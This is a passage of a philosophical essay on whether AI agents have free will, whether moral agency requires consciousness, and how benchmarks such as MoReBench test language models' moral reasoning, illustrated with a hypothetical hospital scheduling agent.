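One objection is that the higher-level description leaves out whatever determines which action the agent takes. If all we know is that someone tossed a coin, it could land either way, but the coin doesn't have free will. List can reply that we don't need beliefs and goals to explain a coin. But if the agent's beliefs and goals could lead to either action, something else must have led it to cancel, and this looks like luck. Johnson's example of John and Jack has the same problem, since nothing in their beliefs or desires explains why only John decides to shoot.

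List's discussion of Martin Luther suggests a partial answer. Luther supposedly told those who wanted him to recant that he could "do no other". List thinks he could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. So an option can be open to someone even when she has decisive reasons against it, and her rejecting it isn't luck. This answer works less well when the reasons are evenly balanced, as they may be for the hospital agent, but people face the same difficulty.

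List's condition still excludes some cases. If the booking system blocked every cancellation that a human hadn't approved, the agent could not cancel Mrs Bell's appointment however long it deliberated. It would be like Locke's man, who could not leave the locked room, except that the agent might attempt the blocked action.

### Do some AI agents already have free will?

Unlike List, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, claims that some existing AI systems have free will. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that we must assume the latest AI agents have it if we want to understand and predict them. He discusses Voyager, a real language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone.

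The abstract of Martela's paper, in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will*, limits his claim to "functional" free will. An entity has this if the only workable way to explain its behaviour is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He does not claim that these agents are conscious. He also leaves aside "physical" free will, which would require intentions that alter physical chains of cause and effect. List rejects this distinction because it makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind. In his view, free will was never a physical property.

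Voyager is better evidence than Spitenik, because Martela decides how Spitenik behaves and can make it fit his argument. But showing that it is useful to describe Voyager in terms of goals doesn't show that no other explanation would work. Hanna and Ameisen explained why a model wrote "an" by tracing its internal features, without treating the model as an agent. Nobody can yet explain a long Minecraft session in such detail, but that may be because our tools are too limited.

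*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List confuses functional autonomy with the kind of free will that makes someone responsible. It proposes a higher threshold, the capacity to revise one's ultimate ends in light of one's values. The hospital agent might decide that Mrs Bell's long wait matters more than it had assumed, but presumably it couldn't decide that running the scanner efficiently wasn't worth doing.

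The criticism is partly unfair to List, who says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. He thinks that great apes probably have free will and that responsibility also requires moral cognition. The proposed threshold may also be too high, since some people never question their ultimate ends but still seem responsible for what they do. But the paper is right that a company could misuse the phrase "free will" to blame its software for a harm. Martela's suggestion that responsibility may move from developers to AI agents illustrates this risk.

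### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models don't make choices in the sense that matters for responsibility. He writes about transformers, the design behind most language models. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
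3. Agency of this kind is the form of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own, so they lack free will of this form.
5. Therefore, they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's action expresses a commitment, though a bad one. People also blame a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy, even though her lapse doesn't express a commitment, because she had agreed to look after the child and failed to do so. The premise is therefore plausible if it concerns the sort of being that can be responsible, rather than every act for which someone is to blame.

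Intentionality, in the second premise, means being about something. When a person thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog, and it means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, not made a mistake. Keshet calls the person's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived.

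The contrast is clear in these two cases, but he doesn't give a test for harder ones. He allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a wholly physical basis, so being physical doesn't rule a system out. The requirement seems to be that the state has meaning for the system itself. If this requires experience, then the second premise makes consciousness a condition of responsibility, and that claim needs its own defence. If it only requires that the system use the state to guide what it does and correct itself when it is wrong, a machine might qualify.

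The third premise makes Keshet's disagreement with List smaller than it looks. List uses "free will" for an ability that explains behaviour, while Keshet uses it for the agency that responsibility requires. The hospital agent could have that ability but lack that agency. List and Keshet also both deny that free will depends on being unpredictable.

### Sampling and training

Keshet's case depends mostly on the fourth premise. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. After "I will", the hospital agent might give "cancel" 70 per cent and "ask" 20 per cent. The software then usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If someone ran the agent again, it might ask staff instead. Keshet argues that this variation isn't choice, because randomness doesn't make an action anybody's own.

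He is right about this, but it doesn't settle whether the agent chooses. The same question arises when developers set a model to take the most probable word every time, without sampling. If anything in the agent resembles a choice, it is the process that made "cancel" so much more probable than "ask". Similarly, a person who tosses a coin to pick between two restaurants has already chosen which two to consider.

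Keshet's description of training also leaves out an important stage. He says that models learn to predict the next word in human-written text, and that "sampling is not used during training". This is true of the first stage. But developers then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers or actions, these are scored, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Sampling is a normal part of this stage, and the goal is no longer just to match human text.

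Further training seems to change models a good deal. In the study by Ajayi and colleagues, the version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text kept the right order in 10.1 per cent of sequences, while the finished model, with reasoning off, did so in 79.5 per cent. The researchers scored the two versions differently, so training may not explain the whole gap.

However, reinforcement doesn't by itself make actions a system's own. Menace, the matchbox machine, also samples its moves while it learns, and reinforcement shapes them, but nobody thinks it is committed to playing in the corner. Correcting Keshet's account of training removes one of his reasons for the fourth premise but doesn't show that the premise is false.

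### Owning an action

Keshet writes that a model's output comes from a computation without "self-reference or ownership", and that there is no evidence that models attribute actions to themselves. Experiments have begun to provide such evidence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected representations of concepts into models' internal states and found that the models could sometimes detect and name the injected concepts.

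A LessWrong post about the paper describes another experiment. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer, as if the model had written it. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. But when the researchers also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal states from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intended. It therefore seems to have checked those earlier states to judge whether it had meant the word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this most clearly.

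For the hospital agent, a similar ability would mean distinguishing a cancellation it had decided on from one that a software fault had added to its record. This is a modest kind of ownership, but more than Keshet allows. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models' ability to detect injected concepts comes largely from the training that follows text prediction. Keshet leaves out this later training.

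The ability is also unreliable. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that models can notice that something has been altered without knowing what, and that they often make up a common, concrete concept such as "apple". Recognising an action as one's own is also only part of owning it in Keshet's sense, which includes being prepared to justify it or admit it was wrong.

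List's point about levels of description counts against another part of the fourth premise. Keshet says that language models are fully characterised by the way they turn inputs into probable outputs, so statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what they do. But a complete description at one level doesn't rule out a true description at another. Dennett often pointed out that a person consists of trillions of cells, none of which has a mind. If computing probabilities ruled out acting for reasons, being made of mindless cells would rule it out for us too. This doesn't prove that models act for reasons, but it means that Keshet needs evidence about how they behave and what happens inside them, not just the fact that they compute probabilities.

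### Keshet's replies to objections

One of four objections Keshet considers in an appendix is that a system is an agent if we can usefully treat it as having beliefs and desires. He replies that treating a system *as if* it had beliefs helps us predict what it will do but doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to it. This is a good reply to Dennett, who defined having beliefs and desires as being predictable in this way. It is less effective against List, who treats successful explanation only as evidence that a system has them. Keshet would need to explain why that evidence is poor.

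Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a machine with the right organisation would have beliefs. Keshet answers that a machine could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists usually care about how a system is organised inside, not only its inputs and outputs. The experiments that change internal states are relevant because they show what role those states play.

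In reply to compatibilists, Keshet accepts that free will may require only responsiveness to reasons and ownership of one's actions, but says that models have neither. Researchers can test responsiveness by changing the reasons and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes intelligibly. A model that failed such tests would support his claim, but he can't assume that every model will fail.

Keshet's most persuasive reply concerns models that produce good moral arguments. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one in a different conversation. Keshet thinks it cannot reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. The first claim is doubtful, since someone can show a model both answers and ask it to resolve the conflict. The second is harder to rebut, because the model may have no trace of the resolution the next day.

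Suppose the hospital agent's apology to Mrs Bell includes a promise that nobody will move her next appointment. A month later another urgent request arrives. If the agent has no record of the promise, it can keep it only by accident. The hospital could give the agent a memory, so that it finds the promise and looks for another slot even though moving Mrs Bell's appointment would be easier. Keshet would say that the agent is still only following a note, but people also write their promises down and consult their diaries. They are committed because they treat the entry as a reason not to do what would otherwise suit them.

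## Whether moral agency requires consciousness or feeling

If the hospital agent looked up its promise to Mrs Bell and kept it even if that meant giving something up, it would be doing part of what a person does when keeping a promise. Many people would still deny that it was a moral agent, because it would presumably feel nothing if it let her down.

People who say that moral agency requires consciousness or feeling might mean that a moral agent needs phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences that feel like something, or that it needs moral emotions such as sympathy and guilt. Emotions as we know them are felt, so a being that has them must be conscious. But a conscious being might lack moral emotions. Someone could enjoy music and suffer from toothache without ever feeling sorry for anyone. Studying such a person could help show whether moral agency requires emotion, but not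 whether it requires consciousness.

### Himma's argument

In 2009 Kenneth Einar Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, argued that the standard account of moral agency already presupposes consciousness:

1. A moral agent is accountable for what it does.
2. A being is accountable only if it can choose its acts freely and knows right from wrong.
3. Both abilities presuppose consciousness.
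4. Therefore, only conscious beings can be moral agents.

If he is right, a computer could be a moral agent only if it could be conscious.

In Himma's example, a man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry doesn't freely choose what he does next. To know right from wrong, a person must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles such as the one against harming innocent people, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases.

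None of this mentions experience, as Himma admits. He supports the third step mainly by arguing that it is rational to praise or blame only beings that can feel states like pride and shame. But this argument supports a requirement of moral emotion better than a requirement of consciousness. It implies that we shouldn't blame a conscious fraudster who can't feel shame, yet most people think shamelessness makes a fraudster worse. Blame also does more than make people ashamed. Mrs Bell might complain to the hospital to get an explanation. People also blame companies, which feel nothing, although their employees do.

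Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) replies in detail to arguments of this kind. If the point of praising someone is to make her happy, there is no point in praising a being that can't be happy. But such a being could still deserve praise if it did the right thing for the right reason.

### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that moral agents must feel. Philosophers of mind imagine zombies, creatures that are physically identical to people and behave just like them but have no experiences, usually to argue that consciousness is something beyond the physical. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise to them, all without compassion or remorse. It could clearly do good and harm, but a hurricane can do both without being a moral agent. Véliz thinks the zombie could not be a moral agent either, and that algorithms resemble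 it because they make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, without feeling anything.

Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
2. To do this, it must understand and care about what its actions do to others, such as causing pain.
3. A being that has never felt pleasure or pain can neither understand pain in this way nor care about it.
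4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because it can't want to relieve her aching arms. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps weighted by importance. People, by contrast, imagine what their actions will do to others and flinch or feel pleased at the thought. They needn't have felt every kind of pain to do this, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

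If Véliz is right, a machine would have to be sentient (able to feel pleasure and pain) to identify ethical problems and respond well to them. Moor's third and fourth grades of ethical machine would then be the same.

Some of Véliz's supporting points fit older programs better than language models. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it, and that its instructions are at best rough substitutes for moral reasons. For example, a programmer might tell a robot never to make people cry and then have to add an exception for vaccinating children. But language models don't work from a list of rules and exceptions, and people often change a model's answer by arguing with it, though this doesn't show that the model understands the argument. Véliz's case therefore depends mostly on the link between feeling and understanding.

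### Could a being know that pain is bad without having felt any?

Semler thinks a being with no experiences could have the concept of pain. You can think about a neighbour's migraine without feeling it, and such a being could do the same. It could know what causes pain, how pain affects people, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is usually wrong. It would lack only knowledge of what pain feels like. Semler compares it to Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but they generally assume that she already has the concept of red.

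Semler also doubts that a little experience helps as much as Véliz supposes. Having been sad isn't enough to understand depression, and a depressed friend might resent being told that it is. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can still understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

The octopus example supports Semler's argument less than it seems to. People who have been in pain know roughly what they would be inflicting. A being that had never felt anything would be more like a man with no sense of taste who has learned from critics which wines are good. He can choose a wine his guests will enjoy without knowing what they enjoy about it. Véliz is right that a moral zombie would be missing something. If pain is bad because of how it feels, the zombie could know that pain is bad without fully grasping what makes it bad.

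It's much less clear that the missing knowledge is necessary for responsibility. People with a rare inherited condition never feel physical pain, and nobody thinks this entitles them to hurt others. Their case doesn't refute Véliz, because they know other kinds of suffering, such as grief. But suppose a man who has never suffered in any way treads on people's feet for fun. He has heard them scream, and he knows they badly want him to stop. Not knowing what pain feels like would be a poor excuse, though it might make us blame him a little less.

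Many wrongs also don't involve pain. If the hospital agent let a manager's friend jump the queue, it would treat the other patients unfairly even if they never found out. It could understand this by comparing how long each patient had waited and how ill each one was. Véliz could say that fairness matters only because patients' lives can go well or badly for them. But this would be a reason to think the patients must be able to feel, not that the agent must.

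Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the case for such a being is partly speculative. One of Semler's examples is a zombie that has harmed someone, knows it was wrong, can explain why and offers compensation. Véliz would deny that the zombie knows it was wrong, so the example will persuade only those who already think moral knowledge doesn't require feeling. It is easier to accept Semler's more modest conclusion that anyone who thinks consciousness is necessary still has to explain why.

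### Acting well without feeling

A nurse near the end of a night shift may bring a patient painkillers while feeling nothing except tiredness, and most people would still give her credit for it. So a good action doesn't have to come with a feeling. But this doesn't show that someone could be a moral agent without ever having felt anything, because the nurse may be relying on habits that sympathy helped to form years ago.

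Véliz's claim that a being without feelings cannot care is harder to assess. She quotes David Shoemaker, who thinks that without emotion all our options would rank equally. This may be true of people, but a chess program presumably feels nothing and still rates some moves much higher than others. Semler argues that a being without consciousness could want other people to do well, since desires needn't involve any particular feeling. For example, a teacher who wants a marker so that she can write on the board usually feels no longing for it.

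Caring about a person involves more than wanting a marker, but it isn't simply a feeling, since a father cares about his daughter even while he is asleep. His caring consists partly in what he notices, what he gives up for her and what he does when she is in trouble, and a machine might have something like this. But he would also be distraught if she were badly hurt. If he felt nothing, people would doubt that he had ever cared about her, even if he had always driven her to school. A machine could therefore have the part of caring that guides action but lack the feeling, which people often value most. Such a machine would be a poor friend, but it might still be able to act for moral reasons.

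### What psychopathy impairs

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits including superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. In prisons, clinicians usually assess it with a 20-item checklist, scoring each item from 0 to 2, and commonly set the threshold at 25 or 30 out of 40. Sackris explains in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared one of his psychopathic patients to a colour-blind man. The patient could talk about good and evil, but Cleckley thought the words meant nothing to him.

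Véliz uses psychopathy to answer the objection that algorithms would be moral agents if they were more intelligent. Like Richart, she thinks psychopaths are not full moral agents, however intelligent they are. If she is right, psychopaths are evidence that moral agency requires moral emotion. But because they feel pleasure and pain, they can't show whether a being with no experiences at all could be a moral agent. Véliz suggests that psychopaths may be less sensitive to pain than other people, but studies of this have had mixed results.

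In 1995 the psychologist Robert Blair tested whether psychopathic offenders could distinguish moral rules from conventions, as young children do when they say that hitting is wrong whoever allows it. Blair's psychopaths didn't draw this distinction reliably. They tended to say that breaking any rule, moral or conventional, would be wrong even if those in charge allowed it. Blair thought they were trying to appear reformed to get out sooner. But Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that the answers might instead mean that psychopaths see all rules as moral ones. Blair's sample was small, and later studies only partly replicated his findings.

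Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove offenders' incentive to look reformed. They told 109 offenders that half of the acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which ones. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did, but those who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse. Levy objects that the task tested whether offenders knew what most people think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a society condemns without condemning them herself. Telling the offenders how many acts belonged in each group also made the task easier.

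Other tests of moral judgement have found small differences linked to psychopathy. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. Some studies asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several, and others examined how people justify their moral decisions. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. In the unpublished studies the correlation was only 0.03, which could easily be chance. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person as atypical, but many moral philosophers would defend it, so an unusual answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

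More specific tests sometimes find clearer differences. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders were more lenient than other offenders towards people who caused harm by accident. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathic traits in ordinary adults affected judgements about frightening people more than judgements about injuring them. A study in *Beyond Trolleyology* asked some people what they themselves found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ in their own standards as well as in their understanding of society's.

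Even the claim that psychopaths lack empathy is now in dispute. In 1997 Blair and his colleagues found that psychopathic men had a weaker skin-conductance response than other men to pictures of crying faces. But Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues that found little evidence of an empathy deficit. The review covered 1,672 results from 66 studies, and 89 per cent were not statistically significant. This is a reason to doubt the deficit, but counting results can't rule out a modest one, because a study may miss a real difference. Many of the tests also asked people to name the emotion on a face, which someone could do well without caring how the other person felt.

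Brain scans haven't settled whether psychopaths have reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Sackris reports that two analyses of scanning studies disagreed about this, even though they had 16 studies in common. He argues that moral judgement probably isn't a separate faculty, so a disorder couldn't disable it and leave other kinds of judgement intact. This doesn't quite follow, because people who lose their sense of smell become worse at judging food, although the brain has no separate faculty for that. A lack of concern for others could affect moral judgement in a similar way.

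### Are psychopaths responsible?

The evidence suggests that most psychopaths know which acts other people consider wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether this knowledge is enough to make them responsible. Some think it is, because a person who knows that an act is forbidden can decide not to do it. Others also think psychopaths are to blame, but because their actions show contempt for other people's interests.

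Levy thinks that at least some psychopaths deserve much less blame than other offenders. In his view, they have learned how people use moral words but don't believe the judgements they repeat. He also argues that how much blame someone deserves depends partly on what they intend, and that these psychopaths can't intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer. They have difficulty reliving their past and imagining their future (mental time travel), and Levy thinks this prevents them from fully understanding what a person is. Their attacks on people would then deserve no more blame than an ordinary person's cruelty to an animal.

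This seems too generous to someone who plans a fraud for months and knows it will ruin his victims' retirement. He understands a good deal about his victims' futures, even if his own means little to him. If he also complains bitterly when someone cheats him, he has some idea of what it is to be wronged. But contempt isn't always enough for blame, since a wolf has no regard for a sheep's interests either. Levy's argument would work best for a psychopath who couldn't see other people's interests as reasons, and the tests described above don't show how many psychopaths are like this.

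Semler suggests that psychopaths might be bad moral agents. They may also behave badly for reasons other than a lack of sympathy, such as trouble controlling their own behavior. This makes them an imperfect model for machines. A machine with no sympathy might also have no greed, boredom or desire to dominate, so it wouldn't necessarily behave like a psychopath.

### Hume and Kant

David Hume thought beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. In his view, someone who believes a stranger is hungry won't help unless she also has a suitable passion, such as sympathy. Véliz calls her own view Humean. Rowlands also gives emotions a central role, since he thinks they can move animals to act for moral reasons.

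A Humean can still allow that machines might have moral motives. Many philosophers who now accept Hume's theory of motivation define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. A machine could have desires in this sense without feeling anything. But Hume also thought that people distinguish virtue from vice through feelings of approval and disapproval. If moral judgement requires such feelings, a machine without them could avoid cruelty but could not judge it wrong.

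Immanuel Kant thought that morality applies to all rational beings, whatever they feel. He imagined a man who once enjoyed helping people but has lost his sympathy for them because of his own sorrows. Kant thought that if the man still helps because it is his duty, his action has real moral worth. Semler uses a similar idea to argue that moral motivation doesn't require consciousness. Most philosophers think people sometimes help because it is right, or for the other person's sake, and not only to feel good about themselves. On Semler's argument, a being that couldn't feel good could therefore still have a motive to help.

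Psychopathy might seem to support Hume, because psychopaths are said to reason well but lack sympathy. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett replied on Kant's side that autistic people lack empathy but can make moral judgements and act on them. However, according to Elisa Aaltola, autistic people can share others' feelings but have difficulty identifying them, while psychopaths can identify others' feelings but have difficulty sharing them. If so, autistic people's moral abilities don't show that reason is enough without feeling.

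Kant's view is almost as hard for a machine to satisfy as Hume's. A Kantian agent doesn't need sympathy, but it needs what Korsgaard calls normative self-government. A machine that keeps promises only because its developers rewarded it for doing so would not qualify. Kant also thought that human beings feel respect for the moral law, and that a person with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead. It is unclear whether he would have required anything similar of a rational being that had no feelings to overcome.

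### Whether AI systems are conscious

Véliz's premise that algorithms feel nothing is plausible for a program that filters email, but harder to establish for the most capable AI systems. She accepts that she can't prove it, but points out that she can't prove that rocks feel nothing either, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a machine is sentient. She also suggests that sentience may require a biological body.

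In their 2026 review, Freire and colleagues treat the question as open and separate from how well a system performs. They warn against "linguistic pareidolia", or sensing a mind behind fluent language much as people see faces in clouds. The hospital agent may tell Mrs Bell that it is very sorry, but it learned to write apologies from text by people, many of whom were sorry, so it could produce the same words whether or not it felt anything. The experiments in which models detect changes to their own internal states don't settle the question either, because, as Fenoglio notes, models can sound introspective whether or not they are.

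If moral agency requires consciousness, nobody can yet be sure whether a sophisticated AI system meets the requirement. Semler thinks one advantage of denying the requirement is that we could look for moral agency without first settling whether a machine is conscious. Behdadi and Munthe would stop asking whether machines are really moral agents and instead ask how far to include them in practices that normally assume moral agency. Véliz thinks people can't avoid the original question, because if a machine is not a moral agent, someone else has to take responsibility for what it does.

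## Whether language models respond to moral reasons

Researchers can test how a machine responds to moral reasons without first deciding whether it is conscious. The hospital agent cancelled Mrs Bell's scan to make room for a man with chest pain. It responded to a moral reason if it cancelled because his need was greater, but not if it would have cancelled for any request containing the word "urgent", even though the result was the same.

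A model's writing is a poor guide to which of these happened. *A moral Turing test* reports experiments in which people read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. They had no overall preference for the human justifications, although they tended to disagree with any they believed came from a machine. So models can justify a choice about as acceptably as people can, but a persuasive justification needn't include what led to the choice.

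### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and her colleagues published a plan in *Nature* for testing models more deeply. They distinguish moral performance, which requires only appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which also requires the right reasons for them. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* reports one of their comparisons, that someone who copies the right answer in an exam doesn't necessarily know the subject.

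The distinction matters even to people who care only about results. Brophy was content with an actor who reliably did what a virtuous person would do, but an actor may not know what to do in situations the script doesn't cover. According to UAB Reporter (2026), Haas and her colleagues think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper, doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

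Competence is hard to test partly because a model may only be imitating moral reasoning, which Haas and her colleagues call the facsimile problem. Models have learned from most published moral puzzles and the usual answers to them. The researchers therefore recommend unfamiliar cases in which the familiar answer would be wrong. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child would be the son's half-sibling by descent, which may sound like incest, but the moral considerations are different. A model that condemned the donation as incest would probably be reacting to words associated with a taboo. Such cases don't stay unfamiliar for long, though, because later models may learn from articles about them.

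Some critics think language models only imitate moral reasoning. In IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues that because models predict the most plausible continuation of a text, they don't reason morally. Keshet denies that models have reasons on similar grounds, and the same reply applies. A moral consideration could still make one continuation more probable than another, so we have to test whether it does.

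Another difficulty is that moral questions involve many considerations at once. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if it keeps a surprise party secret, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Haas and her colleagues propose changing one detail of a case at a time to see whether the model's judgement changes only when it should. For the hospital agent, researchers could make Mrs Bell's condition more serious, which should affect the decision, or change her surname, which shouldn't. They would also have to vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief open answer.

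The last difficulty is pluralism. Cultures and professions differ about what is right, and one model may talk to people from all of them. Haas and her colleagues suggest that a model might offer a range of reasonable answers, or switch moral frameworks when a user specifies a context. Current models seem to fall short of this. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgements of real dilemmas with people's, and found that the models' judgements matched people's when most people agreed with each other. When people were divided, the models relied on a narrower set of values than people did.

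Switching between moral frameworks is a useful skill for an adviser but an odd requirement for a moral agent. Freire and colleagues instead describe the problem of pluralism as models' tendency to answer from incompatible perspectives without a stable standpoint. An interpreter at a peace conference can express every delegation's values well, but we'd learn little from this about what she would do herself. A model could therefore pass a test of pluralism and still have no moral view that guides its own actions.

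### MoReBench

Most tests of the ethics of language models have compared the models' verdicts with people's. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise this focus in *Beyond Verdicts*. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (October 2025) tried to score the models' reasoning instead. They collected 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked as a kindness. In others, an AI must decide how to act. For example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

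Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote a rubric for each dilemma, listing at least twenty things that good reasoning should include or avoid. The rubrics contained 23,018 criteria in all. The experts weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically damaging), and a second expert reviewed every rubric. A language model then decided which criteria each response met.

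The criteria fall into five groups. Averages across the 14 models tested, calculated from their individual scores, were as follows:

| What the criteria cover | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Clear and well-supported reasoning | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helping someone find a way forward | 50.1% |
| Logical process: explaining how the considerations weigh against each other | 47.9% |

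(The paper's own discussion gives lower averages, including 77.5 per cent for avoiding harm and 41.5 for logical process, but the ranking at the top and bottom is the same.)

Some of this contrast may come from the scoring, so it is not enough to show that developers have taught models to be inoffensive but not to think. A model can satisfy a negative criterion by leaving something out, even if it writes very little, but to satisfy a positive criterion it has to state the point. Chiu and colleagues also took these figures from the models' working notes, not their final answers, and people's notes often leave out things they have thought about.

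In several model families, a small or medium-sized model scored higher on the benchmark than the largest one, and scores had almost no correlation with performance in mathematics or coding. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, the benchmark partly measures how much of its reasoning a model writes down.

The experts' own answers also show how hard it is to interpret the scores. For 30 of the dilemmas, one group of experts wrote good answers of about 500 words, and another group wrote good answers that reached the opposite conclusion. The two sets of answers scored 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The similar scores suggest that the rubrics don't favour either conclusion. But if philosophers trying to reason well score only a little over half, a model with a similar score isn't obviously reasoning badly.

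### When models write the rubrics

In 2026 Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argued that MoReBench had underestimated the models. The philosophers had written lists of relevant points, while the models had written essays that somebody then checked against those lists. Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task. On 100 of the dilemmas, each model wrote its own rubric, and the automated judge decided how much of the human rubric it covered:

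| Model | Human rubric covered by the model's rubric | Score for the model's open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first three were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable. They had clearly learned more of the relevant considerations than they included in their essays.

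The other four models are a problem for this optimistic reading. They are far smaller and wrote much worse essays, but their rubrics covered nearly as much as those of the frontier models, and two covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Zhu and Lazar conclude that small models also have enough moral knowledge and mainly need better training in how to use it. The measure may also be too easy. A list that includes "considers everyone affected" and "weighs the short term against the long term" will cover much of what matters in almost any dilemma. One way to check is to score a general list written without reading the dilemma. If it also covered 80 per cent, the models' high coverage would be weak evidence that they can identify what matters in a particular case.

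Zhu and Lazar also criticised the human-written rubrics. Under MoReBench's instructions to its experts, each criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 classified 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria examined as breaking this rule. After GPT-5.4 rewrote them and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the new versions, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

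Making the criteria more general may have corrected a fault, but it may also have made the test less demanding. It also conflicts with the experts' instructions to make each criterion specific to its dilemma. Suppose a criterion for the hospital case required the agent to consider that Mrs Bell depends on a volunteer driver. A more general version might require it to consider practical effects on patients. An answer could meet that criterion without mentioning the driver, though noticing the driver was the hard part. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. A test of moral reasoning that barely distinguishes these two models is probably missing something.

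The models' rubrics also included points that the philosophers had left out. In 100 dilemmas, chosen because their human rubrics seemed to have the most unique points, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria found only in a model's rubric and 2,542 found only in the human's. But 2,559 of the models' extra criteria concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Meeting these would improve nearly any essay. The philosophers had slightly more unique criteria about consequences, harms and benefits, 917 against the models' 878.

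The reanalysis gives good reason not to treat MoReBench's low scores as proof that models reason badly. It is much weaker evidence that they reason well, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that it doesn't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

### Irrelevant details

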